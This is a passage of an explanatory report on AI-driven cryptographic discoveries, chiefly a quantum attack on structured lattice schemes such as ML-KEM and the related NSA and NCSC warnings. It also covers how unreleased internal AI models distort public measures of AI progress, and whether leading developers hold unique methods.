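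All three versions of ML-KEM keep n at 256 and raise the rank, from 2 to 3 to 4, rather than increasing n as the table does. Every version can then use the same fast arithmetic on blocks of 256 numbers. Raising the rank also gives finer control over size, because n has to be a power of two and could only double. A higher rank increases the exponent in the new algorithm's running time, so the attack still takes longer against stronger versions of ML-KEM. CIRG therefore advises users to choose the highest security level that each application can support.

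### What the papers changed

The other three papers were more reassuring. Martin says their results support the security of lattice-based encryption, and CIRG specifies that they strengthen the theoretical foundation of the unstructured kind. Anthropic also said it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure.

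A failed attack is better evidence that an encryption system is secure when more effort went into it. If a model spent a month attacking structured lattices and only a weekend on unstructured ones, cryptographers would learn little from its failure to break the unstructured ones. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to share what they attempted, which systems resisted, and how much effort they devoted to each. Companies have little commercial reason to write up their failures, but without those reports outsiders cannot tell whether a system is strong or has just not been seriously attacked.

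CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and need no quantum computer. Their running time grows only slightly more slowly than an exponential. Because the constants in OpenAI's algorithm are enormous, the attacks probably give no advantage at practical sizes, but they are a second reason to be warier of structured lattices in the long run.

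Experts drew different conclusions about the standards. Before the paper was released, Aaronson wrote that, if it was correct, some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were not really post-quantum. He had long asked why the standards bodies did not accept larger keys in return for less structure. FrodoKEM, a well-known unstructured scheme, has a public key of 9,616 bytes at its smallest setting, about 12 times the size of ML-KEM's. Keys that large would noticeably affect browsers and small devices, but Aaronson's worry looks more reasonable now than it did before November.

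*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. CIRG still recommended that organisations continue to adopt them. For most, the alternative is to keep using RSA or elliptic curves for longer, which a quantum computer could break far more easily. Google's circuits need at most 90 million (about 2²⁶) of the slow operations to attack a 256-bit elliptic curve, while the new attack on ML-KEM needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

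CIRG also encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It asked NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

### The argument over the private review

Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the silence of all the AI laboratories had turned the affair into "a clown show". Aaronson wrote that, since there was no imminent threat, he did not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours started.

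Coordinated disclosure normally gives people time to repair a weakness, but nobody was going to replace ML-KEM in two weeks, and nobody needed to, because the attack was impractical. On that view, the private review protected no one and gave the rumour about RSA time to spread.

Before the review, outsiders could not have known that the attack was impractical. The first version of an algorithm is often inefficient, so the reviewers had to look for more efficient versions before their estimate of the resources the attack needed could reassure anybody. If they had found a version that worked at n = 256, the announcement would have had to be very different. The review also meant that advice came out with the papers. An organisation that had read only the title might have concluded that lattice-based encryption was broken and stopped replacing its RSA keys. CIRG's assessment, dated the same day,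 explained why that would be a mistake.

Anthropic could have kept the review and still issued a one-sentence statement in the last week of November. Saying that its result concerned lattices, had no practical effect and did not involve RSA would have ended most of the alarm. Rivals would have learned where to look, but many people had already seen the papers. If a rival had found the same impractical attack, Anthropic would have lost credit, but no one would have been less safe.

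A company has one respectable reason to refuse all comment. If it denies every false rumour, people will notice the first time it doesn't deny one. That would matter to a company with a discovery it could not discuss, and the events of the following week suggest that Anthropic may have been in that position.

Hundreds of people on social media also called Aaronson irresponsible or worse, and one demanded that his university dismiss him. He replied that he had answered readers' direct questions honestly and had said he could not vouch for the wilder rumours. This is a fair defence of his own words, but an expert who repeats a rumour with a warning can expect others to drop the warning. What should have happened, and whom Anthropic should have told first, depends on general rules for handling dangerous results.

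### The NSA's warning

On 2 December the NSA issued a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies wrote that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in current use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. This wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or one that is widespread but further off.

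The NSA used stronger language in its own release, writing that the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, presented a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

An accompanying advisory told the operators and suppliers of national security systems to list every public-key algorithm they use, modernise the systems that issue and check digital certificates, deal with equipment they cannot patch, and move to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. The NSA was especially concerned about hardware. Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, the basic software that runs them. As The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's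 lattice research* (2026) reports, the agency warned that the algorithm that checks the signature may be hard to change during a device's life. A buyer who chooses the wrong device now may have to replace it later.

The NSA would probably have published some of this advisory anyway, because new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Otto points out that the advisory came 30 days before that date. But the NSA could have reminded suppliers of the deadline without mentioning undisclosed discoveries. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, called the statement "not business as usual" (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, reprinting a Wall Street Journal report).

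The government had already brought its timetable forward in June, when President Trump signed an executive order on post-quantum cryptography. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most valuable federal systems, depending on the use. Matishak and Martin explain that the 2030 deadline is for agreeing on keys and the 2031 deadline is for digital signatures, and that agencies have until 2035 to finish everything else. Otto writes that the order moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030, which does not fit the White House's description.

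Late on the same Wednesday, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a joint statement supporting the government's guidance. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that his company had been briefed on something, that it was a big deal, and that he could not yet give all the details, according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Cloudflare sells security services, so it stood to gain if customers took the warning seriously. But eight companies, several of them competitors, are unlikely to have endorsed an urgent and expensive change based on a rumour.

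### What is known about the undisclosed discoveries

It was unclear at first whether the NSA's warning referred to anything beyond Anthropic's papers. Matishak and Martin noticed that the agency had referred to "companies" in the plural and still recommended lattice-based standards, which would have been odd if an attack on lattices had caused the alarm. Both signs suggested that the warning went beyond the papers. A US official then told the Wall Street Journal that it concerned a different discovery.

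On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed to journalists on the record that the discovery was new and valid and affected other algorithms in current use. He said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

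The Financial Times reported some of what he left out. According to an account of its report in newmoney's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI and Anthropic had made the discoveries behind the warning and had worked closely with the US government on how to respond. Two people briefed on the work said the discoveries had not broken RSA-2048. A person familiar with the matter complained that people were confusing Anthropic's published research with the more serious disclosures.

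| | Published lattice result | Undisclosed discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Affects | Structured lattices, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Other algorithms in current use, not named |
| Found by | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, according to newmoney |
| Needs a quantum computer | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Breaks RSA-2048 | No | No, according to newmoney |
| Cost of an attack | Above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | Not disclosed |
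| Who can check it | Anyone | Governments and perhaps some briefed companies |

The strongest evidence in the right-hand column is the NCSC's confirmation, because a named official put his agency's reputation behind it. But the agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans, and he did not explain how it had decided that the result was valid, so it is unclear how independent a check his statement provides. The statements about who made the discoveries and about RSA come second-hand from unnamed people, and are plausible but may be incomplete. In particular, "did not break RSA-2048" does not rule out a discovery about RSA, such as a factoring method that needs a tenth of the computation but still leaves RSA-2048 unbroken.

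On the day of the warning, Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, suggested two explanations. Either the NSA was broadly worried about the lattice result, or somebody had found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers or compute discrete logarithms. Whitehouse's statement the next day all but ruled out the first explanation, and nobody has confirmed the second. Two explanations Carter didn't list would also fit what officials have said. Somebody may have greatly reduced the quantum resources that an attack needs, or found a weakness that affects an algorithm only in certain uses.

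The NSA's advisory contains only a few weak clues. It told operators to find and remove several methods that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies commonly use. But the NSA had never approved those methods for national security systems, so it would have wanted them removed even without a new discovery. Matishak and Martin note that the advisory did not describe any of them as broken. The agency also suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might serve as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. It probably would not have suggested this if it knew of a fast way to factor large numbers. The suggestion therefore supports the report about RSA, but it is much weaker evidence about elliptic curves.

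Web browser security is one reason to want to know more about the undisclosed discoveries. Chrome combines ML-KEM with X25519, an elliptic-curve method, and the combination is safe as long as either part holds. If the discoveries concern elliptic curves, which remains a guess, Chrome's protection would depend more on ML-KEM, which became slightly less trustworthy on 30 November. The connection would still be secure against every published attack, but users would have lost some of the backup protection that a hybrid is supposed to provide.

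For most organisations the advice is the same whichever algorithm is affected. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, told those with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and most others to take a measured approach. But an organisation with thousands of systems cannot change them all at once, and the best order depends on whether the threat is to, say, signatures or key agreement. According to newmoney, large companies asked the US government to explain the threat and publish more about it to limit the alarm. The government had published nothing further by 4 December. Details that would help companies decide which systems to replace first might also help attackers choose their targets.

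## How unreleased models distort measures of AI progress

Public charts of AI progress mostly show models that companies have released, but a company may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it. Leaving out these models makes AI look less capable than it is, and can also make progress look faster or slower than it is. Readers of these charts are rarely warned that models are missing, whereas an organisation deciding which encryption to replace first at least knows that the government is withholding some discoveries.

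### What public measures can observe

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Models often take different benchmarks, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a version for mathematics that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

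1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1 and the model's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. Epoch AI adjusts all these numbers together until they fit the recorded answers, so it can rank two models that never took the same test.

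METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) gives a horizon of 41 minutes for o1, the best model available at the end of 2024, and 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the best that METR had tested a year later.

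METR and Epoch AI need access to a model before they can measure it. They usually wait for its release, and Epoch AI plots models by release date. Developers can also submit models early, and both organisations tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, according to notes published under the title *Epoch AI*. METR takes no payment for such work, but companies give it access and free use of their models, as METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges. Developers therefore decide which unreleased models the evaluators see, and when.

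### How the lag changes the measured rate

Let C(t) be the capability of the best model in existence at time t. Let d(t) be the disclosure lag, the time between a capability existing inside a developer and outsiders being able to measure it. At time t, outsiders see

C(t − d(t))

If the true frontier rises at a steady rate, the measured frontier rises at

true rate × (1 − d′)

where d′ is how fast the lag itself is changing, in years of lag per year. If the lag is constant, d′ is zero, so outsiders get the rate of progress right and only the level wrong. If the lag is growing they see progress that is too slow, and if it is shrinking they see progress that is too fast.

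Suppose the true frontier rises by 15 index points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

| Disclosure lag | True growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 6 months for a year | 15 points | 15 points, from a level 7.5 points too low |
| Grows from 3 to 9 months over a year | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Falls from 9 to 3 months within a quarter | 3.75 points | 11.25 points |

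In the last case, outsiders see a frontier that is nine months old at the start of the quarter and three months old at the end, so they see nine months of progress in three. Anyone who extrapolated from that quarter would predict a gain of 45 points a year, although the pace of research had not changed.

The public frontier advances only when a company releases a record-setting model, while the true frontier keeps moving between releases. The lag between them therefore grows until the next such release, then drops. Analysts smooth this out by fitting a line through many releases. Epoch AI warned that more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster, and repeated its analysis with four ways of preparing the data, including one that fills in values between releases. Three of its four measures showed acceleration whichever way it prepared the data. Repeating the analysis guards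 against a change in how often companies release models, but not against a change in how long they hold them back, because the filled-in values still depend on release dates.

A shrinking lag between development and release can't make progress seem to accelerate for long, because the lag can't fall below zero. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than before. If the underlying pace had not changed, the lag would have had to shrink by nearly 22 months to produce two years of such growth. Companies would have needed models in early 2024 that were almost two years ahead of anything public. There is no sign that they had them, so most of the acceleration must have been real. A false slowdown is harder to rule out, because a company can lengthen the lag indefinitely.

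Even a constant lag between developing and releasing models misleads people when the rate of progress changes. With a lag of six months, an acceleration that begins in July does not show up in public measures until January.

### How long companies have held models back

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an internal model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company launched GPT-5 in August, but *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, noted at the time that the olympiad model was still months from release. Outsiders knew that the model existed and could solve olympiad problems, but they could not test what else it could do.

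Claude Mythos Preview was harder to interpret because Anthropic published some scores but released the model only to selected partners, in April 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, reported that Epoch AI had given it no official index score. Outsiders thought it was on trend, but on Anthropic's own version of the index it seemed to show about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both interpretations used the same data, supplied by Anthropic. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic had published those scores only as a plot, so an outside statistician had to read the values off it.

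If published scores rose by six months' worth of progress in 2.2 months, the frontier may have been moving 2.7 times as fast as before. Or Anthropic may have disclosed Mythos 3.8 months sooner after building it than it had disclosed its previous best model. Published scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations from each other or from a mixture of the two.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Mathematicians can judge the manuscripts, but they can't tell from them how often the model failed or how it would do on a standard benchmark. To assess the model, they would also need to know how much computing power it used. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that for Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated AI agents (models that carry out tasks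 by themselves) for 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. An evaluator who gave the same model an ordinary computing budget would probably see much less of what it can do, so capabilities can stay hidden even after a company releases a model.

OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. A chart of public releases would show GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November, with nothing in between, but that gap is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI's research was moving. When the company restricted work on Astra-class models in August, the computing power it gave them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of that fall, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

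The evidence with the clearest dates comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from the report. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The oldest had existed for at least three months when the report came out. If progress runs at 15 points a year, a three-month delay leaves 3.75 points out of public measures, and at twice that rate it leaves out 7.5. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a company has to test a finished model before releasing it.

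These examples are a biased sample, because outsiders hear about an unreleased model mainly when a company chooses to announce something the model did or lets an evaluator test it. The typical lag between developing a model and releasing it is probably a few months, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether it grew or shrank in 2026.

### What Anthropic's internal models revealed

Including unreleased models can raise estimates of how fast AI is improving. The technical report for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 had estimated that the company's index scores were rising 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate was slightly higher, at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which METR said was because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,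 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same, but he thought the unreleased models ruled out that argument.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. But the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also thought progress before the acceleration might have been unusually slow.

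Adding unreleased models to a chart can cause a new error if the chart dates models inconsistently. Suppose it dates older models by their release, six months after training, and the newest ones by the end of training. If scores rise 15 points a year, the newest models would appear 7.5 points above the old trend. Growth across the year in which the dating changes would appear to be 22.5 points, or 1.5 times the true rate.

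OpenAI has also tracked its models on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the models' scores had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's public figure of 14 since late 2024. The difference would be explained if the release lag grew by less than two months a year. It could also be due to the different periods measured, so this is only weak evidence that the lag is growing.

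### Pressure to hold back and pressure to release

Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models deserve more attention than the chatbots politicians usually discuss. Dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to design biological weapons, appear in internal models first. Developers also use these models to build their successors, so a security failure could affect several generations of models. Thieves and foreign governments have good reason to steal them. The public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers. Acharya and Delaney therefore want more oversight of internal models and better protection against theft.

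The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that companies use models well ahead of their public ones, but it doesn't show that the gap must keep widening. A company earns nothing from customers for a model they can't use. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. This revenue pays for more computing power, so a company that delays a release may also fall behind in research.

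Competition limits how much one company's secrecy can distort public measures of progress. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival and keeps its models private for a year. If the rival releases its models immediately, the best public models trail the best private ones by six months instead of twelve. Competition no longer has this effect if all the leading companies delay release together, for instance because they all fear new models could help hackers. Outsiders could then mistake the delay for a slowdown in research.

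Many people also fail to notice progress in models that are already public. Transformer reported in 2025 that improvements mattered little to average ChatGPT users because older models already answered their questions well enough. The largest gains were in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers never used.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that directly covered some of its internal models. The measurement, called log-perplexity, shows how well a model predicts each next token in text it was not trained on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Important mathematical results began to arrive after OpenAI switched to a model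 at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37% and the later model 47%.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that publishing the company's internal pretraining metrics gave competitors a clearer view of its position. He did so because he wanted developers to agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to exceed them until they could monitor their models better. No comparable figures from other companies are available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

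Perplexity is a poor substitute for a general index of AI progress. The result depends on how a company divides text into tokens and which text it uses. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code. Perplexity also measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, so perplexity would not have shown it. OpenAI's results also show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and another from GPT-6.2 to the next internal model, which gives outsiders some evidence that OpenAI's research is ahead of its products.

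### What companies report about automated research

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. No public benchmark measures this share, which matters because the gap between a company's internal and released models may widen if the internal models speed up its own work.

Anthropic rates AI's role in a task from AL0 (no involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. They warn that an average can hide projects in which AI leads every task. If Anthropic had ten projects of equal size,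 Claude could lead all the work in two of them and 7.5% in each of the others, and the average would still be 26%.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would occupy an experienced person for several days. Even among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

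By OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March.

| Self-reported measure | Earlier | Later | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | An average over very different projects |
| OpenAI agents' success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | The choice of tasks may have changed |
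| OpenAI agents' success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | The choice of tasks may have changed |
| OpenAI agents' working time per day of human work | 3.1 days (August) | 5.7 days (October) | Counts time, not useful results |

OpenAI cautioned that changes in which tasks researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers raise the share of easy tasks from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate climbs from 28% to 44% although the agents are no better. If researchers delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, the published figures would understate the improvement. OpenAI's September post used an AI classifier to estimate success rates and left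 out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Even the figures for working time may not be comparable. OpenAI's September figure was per workday of human labour. Pistillo and colleagues describe the November figure the same way, but Infobae describes it as agent time per researcher per calendar day. People work only about five days in seven, so the two measures differ considerably.

Having agents do more of the work does not speed up research proportionally. If writing code takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% of the original time, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. OpenAI expects the main bottlenecks to become computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate. Some of its pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra together with the company's coding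 agent, but researchers in other areas credited people with all the main ideas they named.

Staff opinions are an even weaker guide. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while METR thought the company was progressing about twice as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its assessment of the risks from automated research, and had criticised the report's staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

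Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. On METR's benchmark, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of success at tasks of almost three hours by the end of 2025. Ten months later, with stronger models, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 46% of real research tasks lasting two to four hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scoring methods differ, but it supports Naam's view that real work is messier than a benchmark. An unreleased model with a high index score may therefore speed up research less than the score suggests.

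Outsiders can't settle such questions, because the companies choose the measures and hold the records. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research complain that companies disclose this information voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own metrics. The reports that accompany new models don't supply what is missing, since they cover only individual models at public release.

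METR had much more access to Anthropic's work than most outsiders do: it saw scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 staff. But Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR could still say which of its findings depended on redacted evidence. It also disclosed that its researchers disagreed about some of the results, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but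 readers cannot examine the missing evidence to judge who was right.

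## Whether leading developers hold methods that others lack

METR could look inside Anthropic, but most outsiders have to judge a company's methods from the models it releases. When one model beats another, its developer may have used more computation, methods the whole field had learned in the meantime, or a method nobody else has. A benchmark score doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Splitting a score into four parts

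Three researchers at MIT tried to separate these causes statistically. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and an estimate of training compute from a standard formula:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

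Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network. Because a score can't exceed 100%, Mertens and colleagues converted each one into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the score after a correction for guessing. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period effect represents shared progress, meaning the improvement common to models released at about the same time, after accounting for compute. The company effect is the advantage common to all of one company's models, which Mertens and colleagues call the company's "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model and covers factors such as fine-tuning for a particular purpose.

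A company effect could come from a secret algorithm, but it could also come from good data, careful engineers or a published technique that other companies haven't adopted.

### What the regression found

Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models, and 45% among ten major developers. Depending on which models the sample included, company effects explained 14% to 34%, shared progress explained 3% to 10%, and 32% to 47% remained unexplained. After allowing for company and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A company with a valuable general method would presumably use it in most of its models, so much of this spread probably reflects what each model was for.

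Mertens and colleagues also compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They then compared an early model that scored at least 15% with the smallest later model that did so.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
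| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and extra compute alone would account for an even larger rise. The paper's headline result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This comes from a similar calculation for the same two models, in which compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

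Methods mattered much more for small models. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and company effects and shared progress contributed about equally to that drop. On this evidence, private methods have mainly helped companies make small models that match older ones trained with far more compute.

Over the whole span, shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Oddly, all of the improvement came by the middle period, since the period effect was 0.70 then and 0.69 in the last period. Among the major developers alone, the gain was only about 2.2-fold and was not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

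### Converting a company's advantage into compute

A company effect becomes a compute multiplier when divided by the slope and used as a power of ten. OpenAI's effect is 0.805, measured against a group of small developers:

10^(0.805 / 0.789) ≈ 10.5

A small developer would need an estimated 10 times OpenAI's compute to match an OpenAI model of the same period. But the standard error of the effect is 0.692, so the 95% range for the multiplier runs from about 0.2 to 550, and OpenAI may have a huge advantage or none. The estimates for Anthropic (8.7) and xAI (13) are just as imprecise. Those for Microsoft and Nvidia, both about 60, are much more precise.

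OpenAI also worries about rivals such as Google, not small developers. Google's effect is 0.627, which makes OpenAI only 1.7 times as efficient as Google. The central estimates suggest that leading companies differ much less in efficiency from each other than from small developers, although the data are too limited to be sure.

### Errors in the compute figures

DeepSeek ranks last among the ten major developers, at 2.3 times the efficiency of a small one. This is surprising for a company known for training good models cheaply, and the compute formula probably explains it. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the formula to all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure in the paper. Applying it only to the parameters used on each token gives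 3.3 × 10²⁴, about an eighteenth as much. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* quotes a similar estimate from Epoch AI, 3.8 × 10²⁴, for a later version of the model.

The error matters because the paper's main check on its result depends on DeepSeek V3. For 16 models with undisclosed figures, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They then repeated the analysis without those models, which left DeepSeek V3 as the best one. They still found that compute contributed the most to the improvement since Llama 2, at +1.5. But the published total of +2.5 is wrong, because the two models' scores imply a change of only 1.8. With the lower compute figure and the same slope, compute would contribute about 0.5 of that 1.8, and most of the improvement would come from better methods and data.

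The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, also looks high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs up to 2025 at probably more than 10²⁶. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated amount, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the improvement. Overestimating a company's compute makes its methods look worse than they are, so an analyst without inside information about the leading companies could easily miss a real advantage in methods.

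### Secrets that the regression would miss or invent

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while thinking. The training method behind o1 was probably the best-known unpublished method of the period. When they put the ten models back, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, so they include no models from 2026. Epoch AI observes in its essay on software progress that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, so the earlier pattern may no longer hold.

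The equation gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period. If a company found a powerful method in late 2024, the equation would attribute much of the gain to its newest models individually rather than to the company. If several companies found the same method and none published it, the equation would count the gain as shared progress.

The opposite mistake is possible when a developer distils a small model from a large one, because the formula leaves out the compute that went into the large one. Microsoft's Phi models, which rely heavily on text written by other models, may owe some of their apparent efficiency to this. A company that trained a model on a rival's outputs, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing, would also seem to have a good method of its own.

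MMLU-Pro also becomes less informative as scores approach 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that on any measure with a maximum, the scores of a cheap model and an expensive one must eventually converge, even if the expensive one keeps pulling ahead on harder work. Log-odds correct for this only if the assumed curve is right. Going from 90% to 95% halves the error rate, which would take about 9 times the compute by the slope above but about 90 times in the paper's simplified model. A small lead in scores near the top could therefore conceal a large lead in methods.

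### Why estimates of efficiency gains disagree

Most researchers have studied how much efficiency improves each year across the whole field. In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a yearly gain of about threefold from data on language models from 2012 to 2023. In their equation, they assumed that every developer had equally good methods in any given year.

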